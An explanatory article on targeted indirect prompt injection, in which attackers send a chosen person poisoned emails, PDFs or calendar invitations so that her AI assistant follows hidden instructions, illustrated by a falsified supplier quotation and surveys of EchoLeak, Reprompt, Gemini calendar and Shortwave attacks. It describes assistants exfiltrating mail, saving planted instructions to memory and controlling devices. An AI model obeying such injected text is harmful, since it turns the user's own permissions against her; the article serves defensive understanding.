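# Targeted indirect prompt injection: poisoned emails and documents sent to a chosen person's AI assistant

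## How an assistant comes to take orders from a stranger's file

Targeted indirect prompt injection is an attack on a person through that person's AI assistant. The attacker sends a chosen person an email, calendar invitation or file containing text written for the assistant. When the assistant later processes the item, it may treat that text as an instruction. An assistant here is a product that uses a language model to read someone's mail, files or calendar and may act for them. Microsoft 365 Copilot is one example, and ChatGPT becomes another once its user connects a mailbox. The language model is a program that takes in text and computes how it is likely to continue, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

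The attack is a form of prompt injection, which *Understanding prompt injections* (OpenAI, 2025) classes as social engineering aimed at conversational AI and compares with phishing. In one of OpenAI's hypothetical cases, a user asks an assistant to respond to the overnight email, and one of the messages misleads the model into finding the user's bank statements and sharing them with the attacker. The delivery resembles phishing, but phishing works only if the person falls for it. Here the person may make no mistake, since asking about an email is a normal use of an assistant.

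### Two quotations

Suppose a supplier emails Dana, a finance manager, its quotation for the coming year as a PDF, and she asks her assistant to compare it with last year's.

Her request is one sentence long and contains neither document, so the product has to find them. According to Microsoft, when a user enters a prompt, Copilot searches the user's emails, chats and documents for relevant material, adds what it finds to the prompt, sends the enlarged prompt to the model and returns the model's answer. This search is called retrieval. Microsoft says Copilot can also draw on the web and on files the user attaches, and the company calls tying an answer to such material "grounding".

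An assistant can also let the model do the searching. The model requests a tool, a program such as a mailbox search or a file reader. The assistant runs the program, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model ends its turn. OpenAI describes it in the *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave. The model can also use tools to send an email or delete a file, but Dana's comparison only requires reading.

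A PDF needs one more step. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, the system for Claude models turns each page into an image, extracts the page's text, and gives the model both.

When the model starts to answer, its context (all the text it has been given) holds the product's own instructions, Dana's sentence, last year's quotation and this year's. The model writes its answer as a continuation of all this text. In the harmless case, the answer is a comparison: unit prices are up by 9 per cent, delivery takes 45 days instead of 30, and the volume discount is gone. Other people wrote nearly all of the context. Dana's sentence is perhaps twenty tokens long, while the text of a single PDF page typically takes 1,500 to 3,000 by Anthropic's estimate.

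### One sequence of text

The exchange looks like a two-party conversation on Dana's screen, but the model receives it as one long sequence of tokens. *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's guide for developers who use the open models it hosts, describes how software produces that sequence. The software keeps a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for directions on how the model should act, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model's earlier replies. A template joins these messages into a single sequence, often with special tokens to mark where a message starts or stops. It can also add a final marker to open the assistant's reply. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

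Model makers assign different levels of authority to these roles. OpenAI ranks its own rules above the developer's instructions, and the developer's instructions above the user's. Tool results, quoted text and images are at the bottom, under the heading "No Authority". In March 2026, OpenAI still described this chain of command as the core of its Model Spec. Under this ranking, the assistant should treat the supplier's PDF as information and give no authority to any command inside it.

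The rule has a necessary exception when a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to a document. If Dana asks her assistant to complete a form according to the notes printed on it, she wants the assistant to follow what a stranger wrote. Ordinary business documents are also full of instructions (quote this reference when paying, confirm by the end of the month), and a good summary has to report them. So a model can't discard every sentence in a file that looks like an order. It has to work out whose order it is and whether Dana asked the assistant to follow it. OpenAI also concedes in the Model Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the spec.

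*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) states the difficulty formally. It writes the input as *x* = *s* ‖ *u*, where *s* is the developer's trusted text and *u* is the untrusted text that follows it. An embedding function *E* turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers. A second function, *f*, takes the whole sequence of vectors and assigns a probability to each thing the model might do next, such as producing a certain word or calling a certain tool. Both *s* and *u* go through the same *E*, so the word "transfer" becomes the same vector whether the product's maker or an attacker wrote it, and the vector has no fixed tag recording its origin. The paper counts the user's words as untrusted too. In Dana's case, the important distinction is between her sentence and the file, but the same *E* processes both.

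This argument shows less than it may seem to, because the role markers are part of the sequence and so give the model evidence about where a passage came from. A product can also keep outsiders from inserting genuine markers. It is still unclear how much the markers influence the model compared with the rest of the text.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models identify the source of a text by its role marker or by how it sounds. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role markers and trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity which marker was present. Because the wording never varied, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the marker. The researchers then took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as tool output. The classifiers still assigned this text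 to the user with an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent, depending on the model, and to the tool with no more than 20 per cent. If the models had relied on the labels, the classifiers would have assigned almost all of it to the tool. The models internally represented text that sounded like a user's as the user's, even when it was labelled as tool output.

Ye and colleagues tested four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, but not the largest commercial models. Still, their result fits the broader judgement in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering but "do not create a hard security boundary". Training can make a model more likely to ignore commands in a file, with varying success, but it doesn't create such a boundary either.

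### Why a database can keep commands apart

Programmers have faced a similar problem with SQL, the language many websites use to query their databases. If a careless site pastes a visitor's input straight into a query, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can have the database execute it. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this attack, which is called SQL injection. The developer fixes the command in advance and leaves a slot for the visitor's input, and the database engine treats whatever is in the slot as data.

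In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the comparison between the two dangerous. He had noticed experienced web-security people making it, and it suggests that a similar safeguard would fix both. In a database, he argues, an instruction is something the engine does and data is something it stores or uses in a query, so a safeguard can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token. Marking out the data, or training the model to rank instructions above it, tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't contain.

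Dana's request shows why a slot is hard to build. A database can store a supplier's name without interpreting it, but her assistant has to interpret the quotation to make any comparison, including the clause that limits a discount to orders above a certain size. The same model interprets both that clause and her request. A product can put the PDF in a labelled region of the context, but the PDF still has to influence the answer, and no one has a dependable way to make the model use the facts in it while ignoring any commands.

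David C prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. This is an informed forecast, not a proof, and the 2026 survey treats stronger separation inside the model as an open research problem. On either view, the assistants people use now remain vulnerable.

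### From direct to indirect injection

The name "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) shared examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. A prompt told GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a text into French. The text contained an order to do something else, and the model followed it. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to stop SQL injection but had no idea how to stop prompt injection reliably.

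In a direct injection, the attacker types the prompt himself. He is working against the product's maker, perhaps to get round a content rule or extract the product's private instructions. In an indirect injection, he writes something that another person's assistant will process, and that person bears the consequences. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's screening software to approve the candidate.

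Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full statement of the indirect form. They observed that everyone had until then assumed the user was the one prompting the model. Once a product retrieves outside material, anyone who can write that material can prompt the model too. They distinguished passive delivery, in which the attacker leaves text on a web page or in a code repository for a system to retrieve, from active delivery, in which the attacker sends it, for example by email. They also noted that an attacker could single out the recipients of an email. A poisoned quotation sent to Dana is active delivery to a chosen recipient.

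The researchers built mock applications and supplied them with prepared content. One application ran on GPT-4 and could read and send email and look up an address book. In one trial, a harmful incoming email led the model to look up the user's contacts and forward the message to them. The researchers also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot at the time, through a browser sidebar that could read whatever page the user had open. Instructions in the page steered the chatbot even when the user could not see them. Bing Chat blocked some wording when a user typed it but not when it appeared in a page.

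The study established that the attack was possible. Greshake and colleagues reported no success rates, because those would depend on what users asked and how each conversation went, but they said their texts often worked on the first attempt. They could not test Microsoft 365 Copilot because they had no access to it. The demonstrations used models from early 2023, so they are weak evidence of how an assistant would behave today, but the description of the attack's route is still much more relevant.

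### The poisoned quotation

Now suppose the email to Dana comes from someone posing as the supplier. The PDF has the right logo and a plausible price list. It also has a passage meant to make her assistant report that prices are unchanged, when they have risen by 9 per cent, and that the bank account in the file is the supplier's confirmed new one.

The attacker sends the PDF to Dana. The passage in it written to steer the assistant is the payload. It has no effect until it enters the assistant's context, so the PDF can sit in her mailbox for weeks. Dana's request for a comparison is the trigger. The product then finds both quotations, extracts their text and assembles the context exactly as it did in the harmless case.

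| Part of the context | Who wrote it | What Dana sees of it |
|---|---|---|
| The product's instructions | The assistant's maker | Usually nothing |
| The request | Dana | All of it |
| Last year's quotation | The supplier | The pages, if she opens the file |
| The new prices and terms | The attacker | The pages, if she opens the file |
| The payload | The attacker | Possibly nothing |

The last row depends on a possible mismatch between the page Dana sees and the characters stored in the file, which are what the model gets. The payload doesn't have to be hidden, though. Dana may miss one in plain type deep in the terms and conditions because she gave the document to her assistant so that she wouldn't have to read it.

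The model may ignore the payload or warn her about it. If it follows the payload, she sees a tidy comparison in the assistant's usual tone, perhaps with a citation to the PDF. She could find the true prices by opening both files, but checking the citation would not expose the false account number, because that number really does appear in the new quotation. Calling the supplier on a phone number she already had would reveal that it was false.

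Access controls don't stop this attack. Copilot can open only what its user has permission to see, but Dana has permission to see any email addressed to her, whoever wrote it, so the attacker's email passes the check. Once the payload is in the context, the assistant uses her permissions for whatever it does in response. In this version, it only writes an answer, and the attacker still needs Dana to make the payment. An assistant that can search the rest of her mail or send data out gives the attacker more options, as shown by EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers disclosed in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025.

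## What makes an injection targeted, and what the attacker gains by it

The attacker behind the poisoned quotation knew who Dana was, how to get a file to her, and what she would probably ask her assistant to do with it. In a targeted injection, the attacker chooses the recipient, sends that person the item by email, invitation or shared file, and expects a particular question or task to bring the payload into the assistant's context.

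Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) made a similar distinction in *Invitation Is All You Need!*. They sent emails, calendar invitations and shared documents to their own Google accounts and attacked the Gemini assistants connected to them. They called the attacks targeted because the attacker chooses both the victim and the outcome in advance, unlike Mirai, malware that finds its victims while it runs. The three marks keep the chosen victim but replace the chosen outcome with an expected question, because the payload needs a trigger. The question can be an ordinary one. In the paper's calendar attacks, it was a request to hear the user's upcoming events, which many people make every morning. Dana's attacker relies on a narrower request, to compare two quotations.

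Choosing a recipient is different from personalising a message. Software can now put each recipient's name, job title and current project into thousands of emails, but an attacker who would be happy with any one of them as a victim hasn't chosen a target. An email with nothing personal in it except Dana's address is still targeted if the attacker needs to reach her mailbox in particular. A useful test is whether success against somebody else would serve the attacker just as well.

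### Cases near the border

A poisoned public web page is usually not targeted. One of the flaws described in *CoSnitch* (2026), a report by the data-security company Varonis, is an example. When a user asked Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, to summarise a prepared web page, the assistant saved an instruction from the page in its long-term memory, where it could affect later conversations. The victim was whoever asked about the page. But if the attacker emails Dana the page's address and asks for her view by Friday, the page serves as an attachment stored elsewhere, and all three marks of a targeted injection are present.

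Poisoned pages on a company wiki are harder to classify. If an attacker poisons the page on expense claims, he has chosen an organisation and can foresee what employees will ask, but the injection is not targeted because the victim could be any employee who asks. If he poisons the page on a procedure that only Dana carries out, he has chosen her and expects her question, but he depends on her assistant's search to find the page. This case also falls outside the definition, because he has sent her nothing. The line is a little arbitrary here, but it reflects a practical difference, since editing the wiki requires access to the company's systems, while anyone who knows Dana's address can email her.

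A CV sent to one recruiter, like the one in David C's example, has all three marks. The applicant wants this recruiter's approval, sends the file to her, and expects her software to screen it. He doesn't need to know her name, only that she is the recruiter handling the vacancy. If he would take any job and sends the same CV to forty employers, he is sending a small mass mailing rather than a targeted injection.

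An attacker who emails thousands of people still delivers the injection to their mailboxes, and may still anticipate a question to their assistants, such as a request to summarise the unread mail, but hasn't chosen a particular recipient. The text could be identical to that of a targeted email. Nassi and colleagues list "negligible scaling effort" among the properties of their targeted attacks, since the attacker only has to send the invitation to more people. Whether an injection is targeted therefore depends on the campaign it belongs to, and an investigator who finds a payload in Dana's mailbox may have to check her colleagues' mailboxes to determine whether it was targeted.

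### Links that carry the instruction

Varonis has also found three attacks that need only one click from a Copilot user. In each, the user clicks a link containing the attacker's text, which Copilot places in its question box and runs as though the user had typed it.

The first, called Reprompt, affected Copilot Personal. According to Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026), the attack needed only one click on a genuine Microsoft link. The Hacker News reported that the attacker's server could then send the assistant further instructions even after the user closed the chat, so nobody could tell from the link alone what data the attacker was after. The flaw did not affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

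The workplace product had a similar weakness. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described a link that made Microsoft 365 Copilot search the employee's mail, calendar and files and send what it found to the attacker. The attacker could even get one-time login codes from the inbox. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but it scored a medium 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale because the attack needed a click. EchoLeak, which needed no click, scored 9.3. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers and said it had no evidence of malicious use.

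The problem recurred in Copilot Personal with CoSnitch. The instruction ran as soon as the page loaded and could access a connected Gmail account, Google Drive or calendar. Varonis reported it to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis saw no sign that anyone had exploited it in the meantime.

An attacker can send such a link to one chosen person, so the first two marks may be present. The third is missing because the link already contains the request, so the attacker doesn't have to predict what the recipient will ask. The text also enters the conversation as the user's own words rather than as part of a document. These attacks are therefore closely related to targeted injection but aren't examples of it. The distinction matters when an assistant's maker chooses defenses. Requiring the user to see and approve text from a link before the assistant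 runs it would block the one-click attack but not the poisoned quotation, because Dana asked for that comparison herself.

### What choosing the recipient gains

An assistant should be more likely to read an email written for Dana alone than one sent to ten thousand finance staff. She is expecting a quotation, so she will probably ask about it. Earlier contact can help too. As Nassi and colleagues point out, Google Calendar lets people restrict automatic entries to invitations from known senders, and an attacker who has already corresponded with the victim may count as known.

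This advantage depends on how the recipient uses her assistant. If Dana asks for a summary of everything that arrived overnight, the assistant may read the bulk mail along with the rest, in which case the attacker gains nothing from having researched her work. If the assistant first searches for passages that match her question, a close match matters much more, as tests of retrieval confirm. Dana may also read the PDF herself, without using the assistant.

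The item can also fit the task. If Dana asks her assistant to compare quotations, a payload that changes one price stays close to her request. A payload written for ten thousand strangers can't match what each of them asked, so its instructions have to be unrelated to the task. A model plausibly follows the first kind more often, though this is an inference and depends on the model. A good fit also helps keep the recipient from noticing anything odd and deleting the email before she mentions it to her assistant.

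However, a wrong detail about the target may be worse than none. For *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) collected information from 180 American workers about their jobs, had a language model use it to write phishing emails, and asked the same workers to judge them. Accurate details about roles and routines made the emails more credible, while incorrect or vague details, or a request that came through the wrong channel, raised suspicion. The researchers got correct information from the workers themselves, but an outside attacker would have to find or guess it.

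The attacker has to guess much of what he puts in the email. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) generated emails from the public Instagram posts of 200 people and concluded that 10 to 15 posts gave a model enough information. But each email contained between 17 and 50 specific details, such as names and places, and only one or two of them came from the person's posts. The model made up most of the others. A finance manager is more likely to notice a made-up delivery clause in a quotation than a music fan is to notice a made-up festival, because checking such details is part of her job.

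Knowing the recipient also helps the attacker guess which assistant she uses and what it is allowed to do. This matters because an attack can depend on the exact product. Reprompt, for example, worked on the consumer version of Copilot but not on the workplace version. A correct guess may stay useful for some time, since CoSnitch was fixed eight months after it was reported.

But the mass mailer can make much the same guess, because a few products serve a very large number of people and a Gmail address suggests that its owner uses Gemini. Nassi and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the victim except an email address. Neither kind of attacker can easily see the finer details from outside, such as whether Dana's employer has switched off web access or requires approval before the assistant sends anything, and an administrator can change these settings quickly.

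The attacker also considers the value of what the assistant can reach. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, centred his argument in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) on the value of the target. An attack that takes effort for each victim reaches far fewer people than one that takes about the same effort however many people it targets, so the targeted attacker has to make up the difference by finding people worth much more than average. That is possible only if value is visible from outside and concentrated in a few people. Dana fits both conditions reasonably well, since her job title is probably public and she handles payments.

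Many people fit neither. The attacker may also spend days on someone who turns out not to use an assistant, or whose assistant can't open the mailbox. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treated such unprofitable targets as false positives and showed that as worthwhile victims become rarer, the share of them that an attacker can profitably attack falls steeply. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* concludes more broadly that many technically possible attacks make no financial sense.

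All of this assumes an attacker who wants money and doesn't care whose it is. Nassi and colleagues also considered a spouse who wants to know where someone is, a colleague who wants a rival's data and a burglar interested in one particular house. These attackers, like a competitor trying to learn Dana's budget, need to reach a specific person. The low yield of targeted attacks is a drawback for them too, but mass mailing is no alternative because attacking strangers wouldn't get them what they want.

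The last advantage is that a targeted email may exist in only one copy. Mail filters learn from repetition and users' reports, and a single email provides very little of either. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) ran into such filtering in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* when they needed an ordinary spam email as the control in an experiment. Many mail programs blocked their first choices, often because people had already reported the text or links as spam, so the researchers had to keep revising the email until it got through.

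Being rare protects an email less against a filter that judges what the email is trying to do, because such a filter doesn't need to have seen another copy. In the same study, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97.25 per cent of 363 phishing emails without flagging a legitimate one. However, the sample contained only 18 legitimate emails, far too few to show how often the model would raise a false alarm in a working mailbox. Phishing aimed at people may also be easier to recognise than a payload aimed at a model.

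An attacker who sends few copies also gets few attempts. He can rehearse on his own account with the same product, as the researchers did, but he can't reproduce Dana's mailbox, her employer's settings or her way of asking questions. If the first quotation fails, he may not find out why. A second and third from the same supplier within a week would look strange to her even if her assistant ignored all of them.

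Mass mailing has no such limit. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on a 2010 talk by Herley, describes the difference in cost between sending five million phishing emails and ten million as negligible once the attacker has his equipment in place.

### A calculation with invented figures

A single calculation can combine these advantages and objections. The attack succeeds only if the email reaches the mailbox, the assistant reads it, the model follows the payload, the assistant has the access or tools the payload requires, and no safeguard or person stops the result. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The figures are invented to illustrate the calculation.

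| Step | Email written for Dana | One email in a mass mailing | Advantage of targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 times |
| Read by the assistant | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 times |
| Followed by the model | 0.1 | 0.02 | 5 times |
| Assistant able to act | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 times |
| Not stopped | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 times |
| All five | 1.35% | 0.0108% | 125 times |

An attacker who wants to reach Dana is 125 times more likely to succeed with an email written for her than by including her in the mass mailing. The largest advantage at any one step, shown as a row in the table, is fivefold, but the advantages multiply across the steps.

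Even so, the targeted email fails more than 98 per cent of the time. A mass mailing of 10,000 emails, each with a 0.0108 per cent chance of success, yields about one victim (1.08 on average), whom the attacker did not choose. That is 80 times the 0.0135 victims expected from a single email to Dana. If the two campaigns cost the same, the targeted one pays better only if access to Dana's data is worth more than 80 times as much as access to the average victim's, which quantifies Herley's condition that value be concentrated.

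The chance of at least one success is a slightly different quantity. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, writes it as *L* = 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ, where each of *n* defences fails with probability *p* and the attacker makes *N* independent attempts. Here the product of the five steps' probabilities replaces *p*ⁿ. For the mass mailing, *L* is about 66 per cent. The targeted attacker would need 51 independent attempts on Dana for an even chance of at least one success, and she would be unlikely to miss that many.

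The defender also benefits because these chances are multiplied together. If the model followed the payload 5 times in 100 instead of 10, Dana's risk would fall from 1.35 to 0.675 per cent, and halving any other figure in her column would have the same effect. The defender can therefore work on whichever step is easiest to improve, whether her employer reduces the chance of delivery or the assistant's maker reduces the chance of harmful action. Lohn similarly concludes that adding a few layers of defence can offset an exponential increase in independent attempts. In the mass mailing, one extra safeguard that caught nine in ten of the remaining attacks would force the attacker to send 100,000 emails to get back to one expected victim.

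Halving one of the five figures halves the product only if the other four stay the same, and often they change. Suppose half of the emails that reach Dana's mailbox are crude and half are careful, and the model follows 2 per cent of the crude ones and 18 per cent of the careful ones, for the average of 10 per cent in the table. Her employer then installs a filter that removes every crude email and misses every careful one. The chance of delivery drops from 0.9 to 0.45, but the model now follows 18 per cent of the emails that get through. Dana's risk falls from 1.35 to 1.215 per cent, a reduction of a tenth rather than a half, even though a vendor could truthfully say that the filter stops half of all attacks.

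Several steps can also depend on the same fact. Correctly guessing which assistant Dana uses raises the chance of success at three of the five steps. If the attacker guesses wrong, the payload may be badly suited to the model, ask for a tool that doesn't exist and run into safeguards he never tested.

The outcomes of the copies in a mass mailing are even more dependent on one another. Lohn observes that when an attacker repeats one technique against a given target, the attempts tend to all fail or all succeed. Something similar can happen when thousands of people use the same assistant. Suppose the 0.02 in the table means that a payload has a 2 per cent chance of working on the current version of the product, and that if it works, it works for everyone whose assistant reads it. Out of 100 such mailings of 10,000 emails each, 98 would produce no victims and two would produce 54 each. The average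 is still 1.08 victims per mailing, but the defender goes through long quiet periods and then has dozens of compromised mailboxes at once.

### Evidence from spear phishing

Spear phishing is phishing written for a particular person, and researchers have compared it with bulk phishing many times. These comparisons are useful here because a targeted injection, like spear phishing, must first reach the recipient's inbox and get their attention.

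The largest experiment that bears on the question is Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. As part of a university's security training, they sent simulated phishing to 7,741 people and counted clicks. Generic emails drew clicks from 3.9 per cent of recipients. Emails that a language model had personalised from web searches on the recipient's address drew 10.0 per cent, and emails that the researchers had personalised by hand drew 24.2 per cent. So automatic tailoring raised the click rate about two and a half times, and handwork about six times. (The paper puts the first gain at 2.74 times and BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from one of the institutes involved, at 2.4.)

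Heiding and colleagues found a wider gap. In their study, 12 per cent of people who got the control email clicked, compared with 54 per cent of those who got one personalised by a language model. A later version of the study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same rates. The study had 101 participants in four groups, so the 12 per cent is about three clicks. Participants had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, which may have made a personalised message seem normal. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues cite an older result in which adding details from the recipient's social network raised the success rate from 16 to 72 per cent.

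Not every result suggests a large effect. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, each further level of workplace information raised an email's convincingness rating by only 2.4 points out of 100. The odds that a worker would say they'd click rose by 28 per cent per level, so they roughly doubled over the three steps from the least detailed emails to the most detailed. The workers knew the phishing was simulated, so the survey is better evidence of which details they found credible than of what they would do when busy at work.

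The most quoted evidence is also the weakest. Barracuda, which sells email protection, reports in *2023 spear-phishing trends* (2023) that spear phishing makes up only 0.1 per cent of email attacks but causes 66 per cent of all breaches. On its page for the full report, Barracuda instead says that spear phishing makes up less than 0.1 per cent of all emails, based on nearly 30 million found in a sample of 50 billion. The second version must be closer to the truth, because if 30 million were 0.1 per cent of the attacks, 30 billion of the 50 billion emails would have been attacks. Since Barracuda confuses email attacks with all emails, its figures aren't a reliable measure of how much more dangerous a targeted email is.

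Field experiments are better evidence, and they support the view that a tailored email gets more attention than a generic one, probably two to six times as much. They also undermine Herley's old argument that targeted attacks must stay rare because each victim takes effort. Czybik and colleagues paid about $0.03 per personalised email, and Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large. An attacker no longer has to choose between tailoring emails and sending thousands of them. If each automatically tailored email had a tenth of the chance of success that Dana's has in the table, 10,000 of them would cost about $300 to write and yield 13 or 14 victims. Most attackers would still not have chosen those victims, so this is personalised mass mailing, but a recipient would have trouble telling it from a targeted attack.

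Attackers may not tailor their messages even when it is easy to do so. In lateral phishing, criminals send email from an account they have taken over inside an organisation. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) cites an earlier study which found that most of these criminals used generic text, even though they had access to real correspondence they could have imitated. Presumably the generic text worked well enough.

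The phishing studies can't measure whether the model follows the payload. Knowing Dana's job may help an attacker get the model to read the quotation without making it any more likely to follow the payload. If targeting left the third figure in the table at the mass mailer's 0.02, Dana's risk would be 0.27 per cent and the attacker's advantage would fall from 125 times to 25.

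## When the assistant reads the poisoned item

In the invented calculation, the attacker's email reached Dana's mailbox nine times in ten, but her assistant read it in only half of those cases. Delivery and reading are separate steps because an assistant fetches items when something prompts it to, rather than loading the whole mailbox into its context.

Delivery depends mostly on controls that are older than AI assistants, such as spam filters. In their September 2025 study *Vulnerability Disclosure*, Heinzelmann and Port attacked Shortwave, an email program that adds an assistant to a Gmail account. Each attack began with a single email. None would have worked if Google had classed the sender's mail as spam, because Shortwave then treats it as spam too.

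A calendar invitation may face a weaker check. Google Calendar has a known-senders setting and another that holds an invitation back until the user has responded by email, but Nassi and colleagues expect that most people have never changed the default. They also note Google's warning to users that the known-senders setting may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts, which could discourage people from choosing it.

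### Four triggers

Dana can bring the poisoned quotation into the assistant's context by naming the file or uploading it. The attacker then doesn't have to predict her words, only that she will give the file to her assistant instead of reading it herself. But she makes the request while thinking about that file, so she is more likely than usual to notice something odd in the answer.

When Dana asks a general question, such as "What is on my calendar?" or "What came in overnight?", the assistant fetches everything from a certain period, whatever its subject. The attacker only has to guess that period and get his item into it, which he can do without knowing anything about her work.

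Shortwave made this trigger easier to predict by offering two ready-made requests in every new chat, one to organise the inbox and one to find urgent emails. Clicking either made the assistant search the inbox and pass the text of the selected emails to the model. Heinzelmann and Port wrote a payload for each request, and the malicious email only had to be among those selected. In some of their attacks, the assistant also saved an instruction to its memory. That instruction was then in the context of every new conversation, so the attack no longer depended on the assistant finding the email.

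The third trigger is a question about a related subject. Dana asks what the company will spend on packaging next year, without mentioning the quotation, and the assistant searches her data for anything relevant. This trigger takes the most guesswork because the attacker has to anticipate the subject and roughly how she will word the question. His item also has to rank above her genuine documents in the search results.

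The fourth is an assistant that processes new mail unprompted. The attacker only has to guess that Dana has switched on such a feature. Nassi and colleagues warned about this kind of attack but did not demonstrate it. Their example was Apple Intelligence, which summarises notifications as messages come in. If the feature can only write summaries, the attacker could do no more than falsify one, but he could do more with a feature that files or answers mail.

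### Invitations to a Gemini user

The study by Nassi and colleagues, published in August 2025, gives the fullest account of attacks triggered by a general question. The researchers attacked Gemini's web and mobile applications and Google Assistant. In most of the demonstrations, the payload was in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant's calendar tool returned the titles, which brought the payload into the context. Often nothing harmful happened until the user's next message, which could be a simple thank-you. The assistant then deleted an appointment, opened the windows of a flat with smart-home controls, or started a video call that filmed the user.

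The paper lists 14 scenarios. The researchers took one, disinformation planted in the assistant's long-term memory, from earlier work. They described another, a worm that would spread through the victim's email contacts, as an extension of a data-theft demonstration and did not report testing it.

They rated four scenarios as critical, two as very high, four as high, three as medium and one as low. (The paper gives the share rated high or above as 73 per cent, but ten out of 14 is 71.) Each rating combines the harm an attack would do with its likelihood, and the likelihood is the average of six scores between 0 and 3. According to the paper's description, a typical scenario scores as follows:

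- equipment, 3, because a laptop is enough
- expertise, 2, for someone with a computing degree
- opportunity, 3, because the attack can happen at any time
- knowledge, 2, because the attacker needs the victim's email address
- preparation, 3, for less than a day
- user interaction, 2, for a request that people make often

The average is 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5, and the researchers call anything from 2.4 upwards "very likely". If the trigger were a request they consider less frequent, such as one for recent Google Docs, user interaction would score 1, the average would fall to 2.33, and the rating would drop to "likely".

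None of the six scores measures how often the model follows the payload. "Very likely" therefore means that the attack is easy to attempt, and the ratings give little indication of how often it would succeed. The researchers recorded successful attacks on their own accounts but gave no success rates.

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Google responded by asking users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, improving its handling of suspicious links and deploying classifiers to detect injections. It said it had tested these changes by rerunning the original attacks and many variations. Google also called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks against its working products.

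These measures act after the assistant starts reading. Nassi and colleagues re-rated the scenarios with their proposed protections in place, and the worst rating fell from critical to medium. The score for user interaction stayed at 2 because people would keep asking about their calendars.

### What "zero-click" means

Writers on AI assistants generally call an attack "zero-click" if the victim doesn't have to click anything or interact with a message, even if the victim has to do something else. Fortune (2025) presented EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent for that reason. Ravia (2025), whose team found the flaw, also used the term in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, but in his account the email reached Copilot's context only when the user asked about a subject that seemed to match it.

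*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the same flaw, counts an attack as zero-click only if data can reach the attacker without the user clicking a link. ReLeak, a later group of flaws in the same product, was also called zero-click. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the victim didn't have to open the email, click a link or approve an action. But Copilot still had to process the email as part of a normal request. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) gives the example of a victim who asks Copilot to manage the inbox.

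Nassi and colleagues faced the same naming problem with their calendar attacks and settled on "1/2-click". The attacks needed the user to ask a question, so they could be called one-click. But people check their meetings several times a day, which makes the question close to certain, so the attacks could also be called zero-click.

| Attack | Does the recipient ask for anything? | Must she open the item? | Must she click a link or approve an action? |
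|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | No | No item to open | Yes, one click on a link |
| Shortwave's inbox buttons | Yes, by pressing a button | No | Sometimes, to let the assistant open a web page |
| Gemini calendar invitation | Yes, about upcoming events | No | No, before Google's changes |
| EchoLeak and ReLeak | Yes, an ordinary request | No | No |
| Automatic summary of new messages (predicted) | No | No | No |

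Unlike EchoLeak, Reprompt needed a click but, The Hacker News reported, no interaction with Copilot. Only the automatic summary requires no action from the recipient.

The narrower meaning still matters to employers, because training about suspicious links and attachments doesn't prepare staff for an attack that uses neither. It also helps investigators. Unless the assistant processes mail by itself, someone sent it a request shortly before the harm occurred, and a record of that request would show when the payload entered the context.

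### How an assistant ranks passages

When Dana asks about a subject instead of a file, the assistant has to find the relevant documents among her thousands. One common method uses an embedding model, a program that turns a passage into a single list of numbers and is trained to give passages with similar meanings similar lists. The product stores a list for each passage in advance, makes another for Dana's question, and looks for the closest matches.

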